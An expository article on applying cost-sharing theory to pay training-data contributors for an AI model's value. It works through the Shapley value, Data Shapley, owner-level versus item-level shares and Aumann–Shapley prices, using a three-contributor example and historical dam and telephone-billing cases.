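# Dividing an AI model's value among its data contributors by cost-sharing rules

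## The problem and a running example

An AI model learns from data that usually comes from many sources, such as publishers, websites, software archives and paid annotators. The finished model earns money as one product. If its developer agrees to share some of that money with the data suppliers, or a court orders it to, someone has to decide how much each supplier gets. Economists studied the same problem long before machine learning, in dams, airports and telephone networks that served several groups of users at one joint cost. Their theory, called cost sharing or cost allocation, includes rules for dividing a joint total and axioms for comparing those rules. An axiom is a short formal condition that a rule may or may not satisfy.

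Here, a contributor is a person or firm that supplies training data and may receive payment for it. The value to be divided is that of one trained model, or the part of it that goes to data after the developer has paid for computers and engineers. That value is hard to estimate, but the theory takes it as given.

### Dams and telephone bills

In 1933 the United States Congress required the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams, to allocate the costs of its projects among their purposes, chiefly navigation, flood control and power. *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) reproduces the agency's figures. A project for navigation alone would have cost $163.5 million, one for flood control alone $140.8 million and one for power alone $250.1 million, a total of $554.4 million. A single system for all three cost $412.6 million. If the agency charged each purpose its stand-alone cost,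 it would collect $142 million too much. If it charged each purpose only the cost of adding it to a system that already served the other two ($45.2 million for navigation, $33.8 million for flood control and $111.0 million for power), it would collect $190 million, less than half the cost of the system.

Young writes that in such problems the charges must cover the cost exactly, and there is no objective basis for attributing the cost to particular users. The textbook remedy, a price equal to marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), covers the cost exactly only in special cases. The choice of a rule therefore depends on fairness. Young proposes an empirical test, under which a principle is fair if parties with diverse interests would find it compelling enough to agree to it voluntarily.

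Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, looked for "fair" rates that would cover all the costs of a service that an institution buys in bulk and a large number of small users pay for. Their case was Cornell University, where all three worked. No charge on a bulk bill belongs to a single caller. Engineers either include a dam's purpose or leave it out, but a department can make ten minutes of calls or ten thousand, and one more minute hardly changes the total. The three modelled the service as a non-atomic game, which has a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. According to Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, this was the first use of what economists now call Aumann–Shapley prices, which set one price per unit for each kind of service. Text is similar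 to telephone minutes because a publisher can supply a little or a lot, and one more page makes almost no difference to a large model.

Some economists doubt that allocating common costs makes sense at all. In Young's volume, Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg cite George Stigler's warning that allocating common costs to a product is irrational if it changes how much of the product the firm makes. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, attributes the disagreement to viewpoint, because economists want to avoid distorting production decisions while accountants want the books to balance. Both concerns apply to data. A developer deciding whether to license another archive should consider what it would add to the model and ignore everyone's shares. But to divide a fixed sum among contributors, the developer needs shares that add up to that sum, which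 marginal analysis does not provide.

### Three contributors of text

Three contributors, A, B and C, supply 1, 2 and 7 units of text. The text is interchangeable, so only the total amount affects the model's value. A model trained on $n$ units is worth $\sqrt{n}$, so the full model, trained on all 10 units, is worth $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.162$. The units are arbitrary, but a unit of text could be a billion words and a unit of value a million dollars. The square root is an assumption, chosen because it is easy to compute and has diminishing returns, with four times the text needed to double the value. The example deliberately leaves out differences in quality and overlaps in content between real sources.

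A *value function* $v$ assigns to each subset $S$ of the contributors the value $v(S)$ of the model that would result from their data alone. The value of no data, $v(\emptyset)$, is zero. With three contributors there are eight subsets.

| Data from | Units | Value |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1.000 |
| B | 2 | 1.414 |
| C | 7 | 2.646 |
| A and B | 3 | 1.732 |
| A and C | 8 | 2.828 |
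| B and C | 9 | 3.000 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 3.162 |

Only the last row describes a model that the developer actually trains. The others are hypothetical, and the whole method leans on them.

The *marginal contribution* of contributor $i$ to a group $S$ is the rise in value when $i$'s data is added to the group's, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. In the table, A's single unit of text has four marginal contributions: 1.000 on its own, 0.318 when added to B's text, 0.183 when added to C's, and 0.162 when added to both. All four are for the same text, and none is obviously A's share of the total value of 3.162.

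The three contributors' stand-alone values sum to 5.060, far more than the 3.162 there is to share, and the losses from removing each contributor from the full set sum to 1.926, far less. The payments do sum to 3.162 if the contributors join one at a time and each receives the value it adds on joining. In the order A, B, C the payments are 1.000, 0.732 and 1.430; in the order C, B, A they are 2.646 for C, 0.354 for B and 0.162 for A. Every order gives the same total because each payment is the increase over the value already reached. But A receives about six times as much by joining first as by joining last, and a training run that mixes everyone's text together has no order of arrival. The best-known rule, the Shapley value, averages each contributor's payment over all the orders.

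Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the model is worth. Suppose a developer wants a translation model, and one source holds English sentences while another holds their French translations. A model trained on either source alone is worth nothing, and a model trained on both is worth 1. Each source then has a marginal contribution of 1 when added to the other, so paying both that amount would cost twice what the model is worth.

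### Conditions on a rule

For every value function $v$, a sharing rule $\varphi$ gives each contributor $i$ a share $\varphi_i(v)$. Three conditions on such rules come up often.

*Budget balance* requires the shares to add up to the value of the full model: $\sum_i \varphi_i(v) = v(N)$, where $N$ is the set of all contributors. Machine-learning papers call this "efficiency", though economists also use that word for getting the most total benefit out of given resources. Budget balance alone rules out very little. Giving everyone 0.316 per unit of text satisfies it, and so does giving the entire 3.162 to C.

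*Additivity* requires that when the value is the sum of two parts, say income from subscriptions and income from licences, a contributor's share of the sum equals the sum of its shares of the parts: $\varphi_i(v + w) = \varphi_i(v) + \varphi_i(w)$. Young's reason for wanting this is that a utility keeps separate accounts for operations, maintenance and interest, and nobody's bill should depend on how the accountant divides costs among them.

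Plausible rules can break additivity. Suppose a developer sells two products that each earn 10, and splits the income between two contributors, D and E, in proportion to what each one's data would have earned alone (its stand-alone value). On the first product, either contributor's data alone would have earned 1, so D gets 5. On the second, D's data alone would have earned 3 and E's 1, so D gets 7.5, for a total of 12.5. If the developer merges the accounts, D's stand-alone value is 4 against E's 2, and D gets 13.33 of the 20, even though the data and sales are the same. Whether that is unfair or merely untidy is open to argument, which is why additivity is the condition that critics of these rules are most inclined to give up.

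The *dummy axiom* gives a share of zero to any contributor whose data never changes the value. Formally, if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every group $S$, then $\varphi_i(v) = 0$. An equal three-way split violates the axiom if one of the three contributors supplies blank pages. The axiom does not determine the share of a contributor whose text merely duplicates C's. That text adds nothing once C's is present, but it would add something to a model trained on A's text alone, so the contributor is not a dummy.

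### In or out, or how much

The table treats each contributor as either in or out. This works for the purposes a dam serves, or for a newspaper that licenses either its whole archive or none of it. But the table doesn't give the value of using only half of C's text, a limitation that matters whenever contributors can choose how much to supply. Shubik describes a value function of this kind as "a production function with values defined only on sets of resources".

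Someone also has to decide what the members of the set are. In Young's example, a mathematician flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago on a single $540 ticket, when separate trips would have cost $720. If there are three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago, the fare could be split among three sponsors or six lectures, and Young says only that the answer depends on the context. For text, the members could be publishers, authors, articles or words. A finer division makes the table of groups longer. When 18 Swedish municipalities planned a joint water supply, there were 262,143 possible groups, and the engineers had to merge the municipalities into six units before they could estimate the costs.

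The alternative is a quantity description. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ list how much of each kind of data the contributors supply, and let $f(x)$ be the value of the model that results. The running example becomes

$$f(x_A, x_B, x_C) = \sqrt{x_A + x_B + x_C}, \qquad f(1, 2, 7) = 3.162.$$

Each row of the table is a value of $f$; the row for A and C, for instance, is $f(1, 0, 7)$. But $f$ also gives the value when C supplies only part of its data, such as 3.5 or 6.9 units. The marginal contribution becomes a rate, the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which is the increase in value per unit for a very small addition of data of kind $i$. At the full dataset, this rate is $1/(2\sqrt{10}) \approx 0.158$ for all three contributors, since their text is interchangeable.

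### From costs to value

In the usual cost-sharing problem, agents demand quantities $q$ of some service and must together pay its cost $C(q)$. Here agents supply quantities $x$ of data and together receive $f(x)$. Economists study the two problems together. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, surveys the division of "a joint cost (or a jointly produced output)" within a single theory, and Leonard Mirman, Yair Tauman and Israel Zang, in their chapter of Young's volume, call the sharing of profit among inputs the dual of the sharing of cost among outputs. The definitions above carry over with $C$ in place of $f$. But an agent wants a small share of a cost and a large share of a value, so the rule that no one should pay more than their stand-alone cost becomes the rule that no one should receive less than their stand-alone value.

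The other change is in the shape of the curve. When unit costs rise, each extra customer makes service more expensive for the rest. Diminishing returns have the corresponding effect on the supply side, because each extra supplier of text lowers what everyone else's text adds. In the running example, rising unit costs and diminishing returns describe the same curve. A model worth $y$ takes $y^2$ units of text, so a value of 1 takes one unit, a value of 2 takes four and a value of 3 takes nine.

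Marginal prices go wrong in both settings by leaving the operator with money left over. Samet and colleagues give a small example on the cost side. Two depots hold 20 units each, and two destinations need 20 units each. Shipping a unit from the near depot costs 10 to the first destination and 15 to the second. From the far depot, it costs 1,000 and 1,500. The cheapest plan sends the near depot's stock to the second destination and the far depot's to the first, for a total of 20,300. Billing the first destination for the 20,000 spent on its deliveries would be perverse, since it is cheaper to reach from either depot and is supplied from the far one only because supplying the second from there would cost more. Marginal prices avoid that mistake. The last unit costs 1,000 at the first destination and 1,005 at the second, where it uses near-depot stock that could have gone to the first. But these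 prices bring in 40,100, which gives the shipper a profit of 19,800.

Mirman, Tauman and Zang's chapter gives the counterpart for inputs. A firm holds 101 units of each of two inputs and earns $25,110 from them. Each of the first 100 units of the second input adds $150 because it goes into a lucrative product. Sales of that product then reach their limit, so the 101st unit adds only $10. The last unit of the first input adds $100. Paying every unit what the last one of its kind adds comes to $11,110 and leaves $14,000 with the firm. In the running example, the same policy pays 0.158 for each of 10 units, or 1.581 in total, which is exactly half the value of the model. Samet and colleagues state that marginal prices divide the total exactly at all quantities only if doubling every quantity always doubles the total. The square root in the running example does not meet this condition, so a sharing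 rule has to allocate the remaining 1.581.

Young notes that in most applications people know the costs, while benefits are often conjectural and open to manipulation. The algebra can't remove this difference. An engineer can price a pipeline before anyone builds it, but a developer has to train a model on A's and C's text without B's to learn what it would have earned, or else guess.

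## The Shapley value of a data source

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a solution for cooperative games, in which players can earn more together than apart. In 1962, Shubik proposed interpreting its axioms as cost-accounting conventions. Economists who use the rule to split a joint cost now call it the Shapley–Shubik method.

### Six orders

Let $P_i^\pi$ be the set of contributors who come before contributor $i$ in the order $\pi$. With $n$ contributors there are $n!$ orders, and the share of $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all of them:

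$$\varphi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \right].$$

In the running example, three contributors make six orders. Each row below shows what each contributor adds on joining.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.000 | 0.732 | 1.430 |
| A, C, B | 1.000 | 0.334 | 1.828 |
| B, A, C | 0.318 | 1.414 | 1.430 |
| B, C, A | 0.162 | 1.414 | 1.586 |
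| C, A, B | 0.183 | 0.334 | 2.646 |
| C, B, A | 0.162 | 0.354 | 2.646 |
| Average | 0.471 | 0.764 | 1.928 |

Every row adds up to 3.162, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. All the text is of the same kind, but A earns 0.471 for its one unit, while B earns 0.382 per unit and C earns 0.275. A earns the most per unit because its only unit comes first in a third of the orders, and the first unit of text is worth far more than any later one.

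A contributor's payment depends only on who is already there, so the formula can also run over groups:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

The weights for each group size add up to $1/n$, and groups of the same size have equal weights. A's four marginal contributions are 1.000, 0.318, 0.183 and 0.162, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and their weighted sum is again 0.471.

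### Why these axioms leave one rule

The argument for averaging over orders, rather than using another reasonable-sounding procedure, is that it gives the only rule that satisfies budget balance, the dummy axiom, additivity and *symmetry*. Symmetry requires that two contributors get equal shares if their data would add the same value to every group that contains neither of them. That is, if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for all such $S$, then $\varphi_i(v) = \varphi_j(v)$.

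For training data, symmetry means payment depends only on the data's effect on the model. A novel that took ten years to write and a forum thread that took an afternoon earn the same if they improve every possible model equally. Someone who thinks payment should reflect the cost of producing the data has to include that cost in the value function or give up symmetry.

The dummy axiom expresses the idea that nobody should subsidise anybody else, which Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, call the central equity postulate of Shapley's theory. They contrast it with the principle that equal quantities should cost the same. Post offices apply that principle when they charge the same for rural and urban letters, although rural delivery costs more. The equivalent for data is a flat rate per word, which violates the dummy axiom because it pays for useless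 words as well as useful ones.

Additivity applies to test scores as well as to income. If a model's score is the sum of its scores on individual questions, each contributor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of those scores. Budget balance matters most when the shares are paid in money. Sim, Xu and Low point out in *Data Valuation in Machine Learning* that it may be unnecessary when a developer needs only a ranking or intends to rescale the shares to a fixed sum.

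The proof that only one rule satisfies these four axioms starts with very simple value functions, in which the model is worth some amount $c$ if everyone in a group $T$ takes part and nothing otherwise. Contributors outside $T$ are dummies and get zero. Those inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and budget balance makes each share $c/|T|$. Every value function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of these simple functions, some possibly with negative $c$, so additivity fixes every share.

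In the running example, the pieces are 1.000 for A alone, 1.414 for B and 2.646 for C, then −0.682 for A and B together, −0.817 for A and C, −1.060 for B and C, and 0.662 for all three. The pair terms are negative because two contributors' texts are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A's share is

$$1.000 - \frac{0.682}{2} - \frac{0.817}{2} + \frac{0.662}{3} = 0.471,$$

which matches the average over the six orders.

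### Data Shapley

In 2019 two groups applied the Shapley value to training data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) wrote *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* while building a data market with a large American hospital. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the market needed a way to divide the payments among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, gave the value its usual name in machine learning, Data Shapley. They defined $v(S)$ as the performance on test data of a model trained on $S$.

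Ghorbani and Zou listed only symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity as conditions, and stated that any score satisfying them must be a multiple of the Shapley value. This is not true without budget balance, because the leave-one-out value, the value lost by removing one contributor from the full set, also satisfies all three. In the running example, the leave-one-out values are 0.162 for A, 0.334 for B and 1.430 for C, which are not a multiple of the Shapley shares. Jia and colleagues included budget balance, under the name "group rationality".

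Much of the early evidence for Data Shapley concerned data quality. Ghorbani and Zou took three datasets that contained wrong labels and inspected the examples in order, starting with the lowest-valued. They found the errors after fewer inspections than with leave-one-out values, which on two of the three models did little better than random inspection. They also valued 1,000 patients from the UK Biobank, a large health database, by how much their records helped to predict breast or skin cancer. Removing the lowest-valued patients improved the models. These results show that the score can help clean a dataset by separating helpful data from harmful data, but they give little evidence about whether the amounts would be fair as payments.

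The two uses have different consequences when a value is negative. In another test, Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 British health centres as the contributors, and the centre in Nottingham received a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but among Nottingham's patients there was no significant age difference between those who developed the disease and those who didn't. A developer cleaning its data could drop the centre, but if the value sets payments, Nottingham owes the others money for having taken part.

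Researchers have since used the Shapley value for more than payment. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the applications into pricing, selecting data, weighting models before merging them, and explaining outputs. The players in these games range from single pixels to whole models.

A price also has to remain valid when the dataset changes. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, note that Data Shapley values a point only within one fixed dataset, so it cannot price a point that is not yet in the set. They define a point's value relative to the distribution the data comes from, and their algorithm for estimating it ran about a hundred times faster than the best methods for estimating Data Shapley.

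### Owners or items

Ghorbani and Zou allowed a "data source" to be either one example or a set of examples. The formula is the same in both cases, but the payments differ. The shares of 0.471, 0.764 and 1.928 come from treating each contributor's whole dataset as one player, so they are *owner-level* Shapley values. Under the alternative, the *item-level* Shapley value, every item of data is a player and each contributor receives the sum of its items' values.

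At item level, the running example has ten players, one for each unit of text, and more than three million orders. The shares can be computed without listing the orders because the ten units are interchangeable. Symmetry gives them equal shares, and budget balance sets each share at 0.316.

| | A (1 unit) | B (2 units) | C (7 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner level | 0.471 | 0.764 | 1.928 |
| Item level | 0.316 | 0.632 | 2.214 |

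C gains 0.286 when the calculation moves from owner level to item level, and A and B together lose that amount. A's unit has a one-in-three chance of coming first at owner level, where C's seven units can only arrive as a block, but a one-in-ten chance at item level, as every unit does.

Economists treat these as two different methods. Sprumont's *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) studies the rule that makes each unit of each good a separate player and charges agents for the units they use. The continuous version of this rule is Aumann–Shapley prices. Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* derives the two approaches from different axioms. Shapley-type values that treat each agent's whole demand as one player satisfy demand monotonicity, which means that a contributor who supplies more, while the others supply the same,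 never earns less. Aumann–Shapley prices instead guarantee that interchangeable goods have the same price per unit. The owner-level shares above break that guarantee, since A's text earns 71 per cent more per unit than C's.

Owner-level shares also depend on how the other contributors are organised. Suppose B and C merge into one company with 9 units. A now adds 1.000 if it comes first and 0.162 if it comes second, so its share rises from 0.471 to 0.581 although nobody's text has changed. At item level A still gets 0.316. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) propose an axiom called faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how everyone else's data is divided into groups. They prove that the only rule satisfying this axiom and versions of the four standard ones gives each group the sum of its items' values. Their main worry is that a contributor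 could earn more at owner level by splitting its data among several accounts.

The proof relies on applying the other axioms to items of data rather than to owners. In the theorem, a contributor is a dummy only if no part of its data ever changes the value, whereas at owner level it is a dummy if its data as a whole never changes the value. Anyone who treats a publisher's archive as a single thing to be licensed or withheld has no reason to accept the item-based axioms.

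Item-level shares also depend on an arbitrary choice of what counts as an item. In the running example the choice is harmless, because cutting every unit in half doubles the number of players and halves each one's share. But suppose the translation model described earlier is worth nothing if any part of either text is missing. If the English text is one file and the French is nine, item-level shares are 0.1 and 0.9. If both are single files, each side gets 0.5. Owner-level shares are 0.5 each however many files there are. Item-level shares therefore fit best where data comes in natural units of similar size and function, while owner-level shares fit contributors who join or leave as a whole.

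Few licensing deals involve only three contributors, so it matters how fast an owner-level share shrinks as others join. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep one owner's dataset fixed and add other owners drawn at random from a common population. For a large number of owners $I$, the fixed owner's value is close to

$$\frac{n_i\, c_i}{\bar n} \cdot \frac{1}{I}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1}\right),$$

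where $n_i$ is the size of its dataset, $\bar n$ is the average size among the others, and $c_i$ measures how much the model would gain from a small shift towards this owner's kind of data. When the number of owners goes from 10 to 1,000, this expression falls by a factor of about 38, and not 100, because the Shapley value gives as much total weight to small groups, in which one dataset makes more difference, as to large ones. The result assumes that a model's value depends on the mix of its data and not on the amount, so it does not cover the running example. The error also shrinks only a little faster than the expression itself, which makes the approximation rough at moderate numbers of owners.

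### When data has a real order

Only the symmetry axiom requires the Shapley value to give all orders equal weight. Moulin and Vohra show that without symmetry, if more data never lowers the value, the rules that satisfy budget balance, additivity and the dummy axiom and never give a negative share are exactly the averages over orders with any probabilities. One such rule always uses the order C, B, A and gives C 2.646. Choosing equal probabilities means deciding that only the value function should distinguish one contributor from another.

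There is sometimes reason to distinguish between contributions. Developers often generate new training examples by altering old ones, or pay a firm to check the labels on data that somebody else supplied. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, sort contributions into classes with a fixed sequence and average only over the orders that follow it. All orders within a class still count equally. Each class as a whole receives the value it adds to the classes before it.

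In the running example, suppose the developer trains a model on C's text and later continues the training with A's and B's. C then gets 2.646, A 0.172 and B 0.344. If A's and B's texts come first, A gets 0.659, B 1.073 and C 1.430. The example assumes the same final model in both cases because the text is interchangeable, but A's share is almost four times as large in the second.

*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops the method for markets in which several firms contribute to one model. In one example, the data alone gives a model worth $a$, and checking its labels adds $\gamma$. The ordinary Shapley value also requires a number $x$ for the worth of the check without any data, a case that never occurs. The data then gets $a + (\gamma - x)/2$ and the checker gets $(\gamma + x)/2$, so the split depends on the number assumed for $x$. With the data fixed first,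 the data gets $a$ and the checker gets $\gamma$, so $x$ is not needed.

They also simulated 100 small markets with three original datasets each. When a second supplier added exact copies of the originals, the model did not improve, but ordinary Data Shapley cut the original suppliers' share to one half, and to one third after another set of copies. Asymmetric Data Shapley paid nothing for the copies. When the new data instead added examples of an under-represented class and improved the model, ordinary Data Shapley gave it almost nothing and credited most of the gain to the originals. Asymmetric Data Shapley by definition pays each group of suppliers for the gain it adds, so the simulation shows how far the two rules can differ but not which is fairer. Other experiments in the same work support using asymmetric values to decide which data to buy. Choosing datasets this way for successive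 stages of fine-tuning a language model gave a better final model than the alternatives tested.

Fixing the order does not always protect the original author. In the translation example, the French text derives from the English one, so the English text belongs in the earlier class. The English author therefore joins first and adds nothing, and the translator then adds everything. The asymmetric rule gives them 0 and 1, whereas the ordinary Shapley value gives each a half. The same objection applies in a milder form to the label check, where the checker receives all of a gain that could not exist without the data.

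Someone also has to declare the sequence. Zheng and colleagues want the market to derive it from records such as timestamps, processing logs and saved versions of the model, and to fix it before anyone sees the resulting shares. Such records can show that one dataset was made from another. If contributors differ only in when they signed their licences, the records show just the dates, and symmetry was meant to exclude questions such as whether an earlier date should earn more.

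## Aumann–Shapley prices

The Aumann–Shapley rule increases everyone's data at the same time, so it needs no order of arrival. It sets one price per unit for each kind of data, using the quantity description, in which $f(x)$ is the value of a model trained on the quantities $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The rule is named after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, whose 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players.

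### Growing every source in proportion

The price of data of kind $i$ is

$$P_i(f, x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t x)\, dt,$$

and a contributor who supplies $x_i$ units of it receives $x_i P_i$. The number $t$ is a fraction of the dataset. At $t = 0.1$ the dataset $tx$ contains a tenth of every kind of data, and the partial derivative is the rate at which a little more of kind $i$ would improve a model trained on that tenth. The integral averages the rate over all fractions from 0 to 1. The line of proportionally smaller datasets, from nothing up to $x$, is called the *diagonal path*.

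By the chain rule, the value $f(tx)$ changes with $t$ at the rate $\sum_i x_i\, \partial f/\partial x_i(tx)$, where the $i$-th term is the rate at which contributor $i$'s data adds value. Integrating each term from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives that contributor's share, so the shares sum to $f(x) - f(0)$. This equals $f(x)$ when having no data gives zero value, that is, when $f(0) = 0$.

In the running example, a fraction $t$ of the dataset contains $10t$ units of text, and one more unit adds value at the rate $1/(2\sqrt{10t})$. This rate is 1.581 when the model has 1 per cent of the text, 0.316 at 25 per cent and 0.158 at 100 per cent. The average rate over the path is 0.316 per unit, so A receives 0.316, B 0.632 and C 2.214. Marginal prices use only the final rate, so they distribute only half of the value.

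The depot example of Samet and colleagues shows the same averaging applied to costs. As the two shipments grow together from zero, the near depot can supply both destinations until the total reaches 20 units, halfway along the path. The marginal costs for the first and second destinations are 10 and 15 up to that point, and 1,000 and 1,005 after it. The averages are 505 for the first destination, which is cheaper to reach, and 510 for the second. Charging these prices for 20 units each raises 20,300, exactly the cost of the plan.

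When all the data is interchangeable, as in the running example, the price is the total value divided by the total quantity. This doesn't work with several kinds of data, because a million words can't be added to a thousand X-ray images. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, describes Aumann–Shapley prices as the natural extension of average-cost prices from one product to many.

### Two kinds of data that need each other

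Suppose a translation model learns from $x$ units of English text and $y$ units of French text and is worth

$$f(x, y) = \frac{xy}{x + y}.$$

Either language alone is worth nothing, and one unit of each is worth 0.5. The partial derivative with respect to $x$ is $y^2/(x+y)^2$. On the diagonal path both quantities equal $t$, so the derivative is $t^2/(2t)^2 = 0.25$ at every point. The English supplier's share is therefore 0.25, and so is the French supplier's. The owner-level Shapley value also gives each supplier 0.25, since each text adds nothing if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second.

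The two rules give different payments when the quantities differ. With one unit of English and three of French, the model is worth 0.75. The owner-level Shapley value still gives each supplier 0.375. The Aumann–Shapley price per unit is $(3/4)^2 = 0.5625$ for English and $(1/4)^2 = 0.0625$ for French, so the English supplier gets 0.5625 and the French supplier gets 0.1875, less than the 0.25 it would have earned for a single unit. English text is scarce here, so another unit of it would add more value than another unit of French.

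Prices therefore depend on quantities, and a supplier whose price falls may decide to supply less, so it isn't obvious that an equilibrium exists. Samet and colleagues proved that one does in a model of transport costs, where for some set of quantities, consumers who face the resulting Aumann–Shapley prices choose exactly those quantities. A data market would need its own proof, with suppliers in place of consumers.

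In both examples the prices are proportional to the marginal contributions at the full dataset. This happens whenever multiplying all the quantities by $t$ multiplies the value by a fixed power $t^r$. Each price is then the marginal contribution divided by $r$. The running example has $r = 1/2$, so its prices are twice the marginal contributions. The translation model has $r = 1$, so marginal prices already divide its value exactly.

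One shortcut is to measure marginal contributions once, at the full dataset, and scale them all by the same factor so that they add up to the total value. This goes wrong when different kinds of data have different returns to scale. Suppose a developer has one unit each of two kinds of data. One product uses only the first kind and earns $\sqrt{x}$ from $x$ units, and another uses only the second and earns $y$ from $y$ units, so each product earns 1. The marginal contributions are 0.5 and 1. Scaling them up to the total of 2 gives 0.667 and 1.333, so a third of the first product's income goes to data that had no part in it. Averaging marginal contributions along the diagonal path from no data to the full dataset gives 1 and 1.

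### The five axioms

*The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) gives five conditions on a price mechanism, a rule that sets prices for every cost function and list of quantities. If a value function replaces the cost function, these conditions apply to payments for data.

*Rescaling* requires prices to change in proportion when the units of measurement change. If a developer counts text in thousands of words, the price per thousand must be a thousand times the price per word. In symbols, if $g(x) = f(\lambda_1 x_1, \dots, \lambda_n x_n)$, then $P_i(g, x) = \lambda_i P_i(f, (\lambda_1 x_1, \dots, \lambda_n x_n))$. A flat rate for every unit satisfies the other four axioms but not this one. If the developer in the running example counted C's text in half-units, C would have 14 of 17 units, and its share under a flat rate would rise from 70 to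 82 per cent.

*Consistency* requires kinds of data that differ only in name to have the same price. If the value depends only on their total quantity, each kind must have the price that the total would have if it were one kind. Samet and Tauman give the example of a factory that makes red cars and blue cars at the same cost and so should charge the same for both. The owner-level Shapley value violates consistency because it pays more per unit for A's text than for C's.

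*Additivity*, applied to prices, requires that if income comes from subscriptions and licences, the price of a page is the sum of the prices it would have based on each source of income alone.

*Positivity* requires that no price be negative, so that no contributor has to pay, if more data never lowers the value at any quantities up to $x$. The axiom allows negative prices when data makes the model worse, as mislabelled examples can.

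Samet and Tauman call budget balance, $\sum_i x_i P_i(f, x) = f(x)$, *cost sharing*. Marginal prices satisfy the first four axioms but not this one.

The dummy axiom is missing from the list because the others imply it. Haimanko argues this by supposing that blank pages have a price $p$ and come in equal numbers of single sheets and two-page double sheets. Rescaling and consistency would then price a single sheet at $p$ and a double sheet at $2p$. But neither kind of sheet affects the model, so exchanging them doesn't change the value function, and consistency gives them the same price. This means $p = 2p$, so $p = 0$.

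### From one kind of data to many

In 1982, Billera and Heath (in *Allocation of Shared Costs*) and Mirman and Tauman independently proved that Aumann–Shapley prices are the only ones to satisfy such axioms. Billera and Heath's proof uses four conditions. Samet and Tauman's proof is easy to follow in outline and uses cost sharing only at the end.

The derivation starts with a single kind of data. Additivity and positivity imply that the price is a weighted sum of the slopes of $f$ at quantities between 0 and $x$, with the same weights for every value function. Rescaling then ties each weight to a fraction of $x$, so the slope at half the dataset gets the same weight whether the dataset has ten units or ten million.

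The next case is a value function of several kinds of data that depends only on a weighted total, such as $(x + 2y)^2$. If the developer counts the second kind in half-units, the weighted total becomes an ordinary total, and consistency reduces the problem to one kind of data. A unit of the first kind then has the same price as a unit of the total, and a full unit of the second kind has twice that price.

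Every polynomial with no constant term is a sum of powers of such totals, some with negative coefficients, so additivity fixes its prices too. For example,

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[5(x+y)^2 - (x+2y)^2 - (2x+y)^2\right].$$

Suppose there is one unit of each kind of data. Under cost sharing, if $z$ units are worth $z^2$ in total, each has a price of $z$. In $(x+y)^2$ the total is 2, so the first kind of data has a price of 2. In $(x+2y)^2$ the total is 3, so its price is 3. In $(2x+y)^2$ the total is also 3, but each unit of the first kind counts double, so its price is 6. Its price for $xy$ is therefore $\frac{1}{2}(5 \times 2 - 3 - 6) = 0.5$, which is also the average of the derivative $t$ over the diagonal path.

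Polynomials can approximate any smooth value function and its slopes arbitrarily closely, and positivity guarantees that their prices then approximate the function's prices. The axioms used so far allow any weighting of the points on the diagonal path, including putting all the weight on the full dataset, which gives marginal prices. Adding the cost-sharing axiom forces the weights to be equal. With one kind of data, the price must be $f(x)/x$, the average slope of $f$ from 0 to $x$, and only equal weights give this price for every $f$.

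Additivity is the axiom that critics are most inclined to drop, but Samet and Tauman show that it follows from two others that are harder to reject. *Aggregation* requires that if two kinds of data always come in pairs, such as a photograph and its caption, the price of the pair is the sum of the two prices. *Separability* requires that if one set of data affects only one product and the rest affects only another, as with a firm that makes cars and shoes independently, the prices of each set depend only on its own product. Additivity follows because a page that helps with both subscriptions and licences can be treated as a pair of imaginary pages, one affecting only subscriptions and the other only licences. By separability, the price of each imaginary page depends only on its own product, and by aggregation, the price of the real page is the sum of the two.

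Economists have also derived the same prices from other axioms. According to Tauman's survey, *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Young used a monotonicity axiom, under which the price of a kind of data may not fall when its marginal contribution rises at all quantities. Friedman and Moulin showed that Aumann–Shapley pricing is the only additive rule that satisfies the dummy axiom, is *scale invariant* (changing the units does not change the shares), and pays the average value per unit for interchangeable goods.

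### From items to a price per unit

The item-level Shapley value extends Aumann–Shapley pricing to data that comes in indivisible pieces. Sprumont treats it as the discrete version of that pricing rule. In *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* (Sprumont, 2004), he derives it from additivity, the dummy axiom and the condition that agents never profit from splitting or merging their demands.

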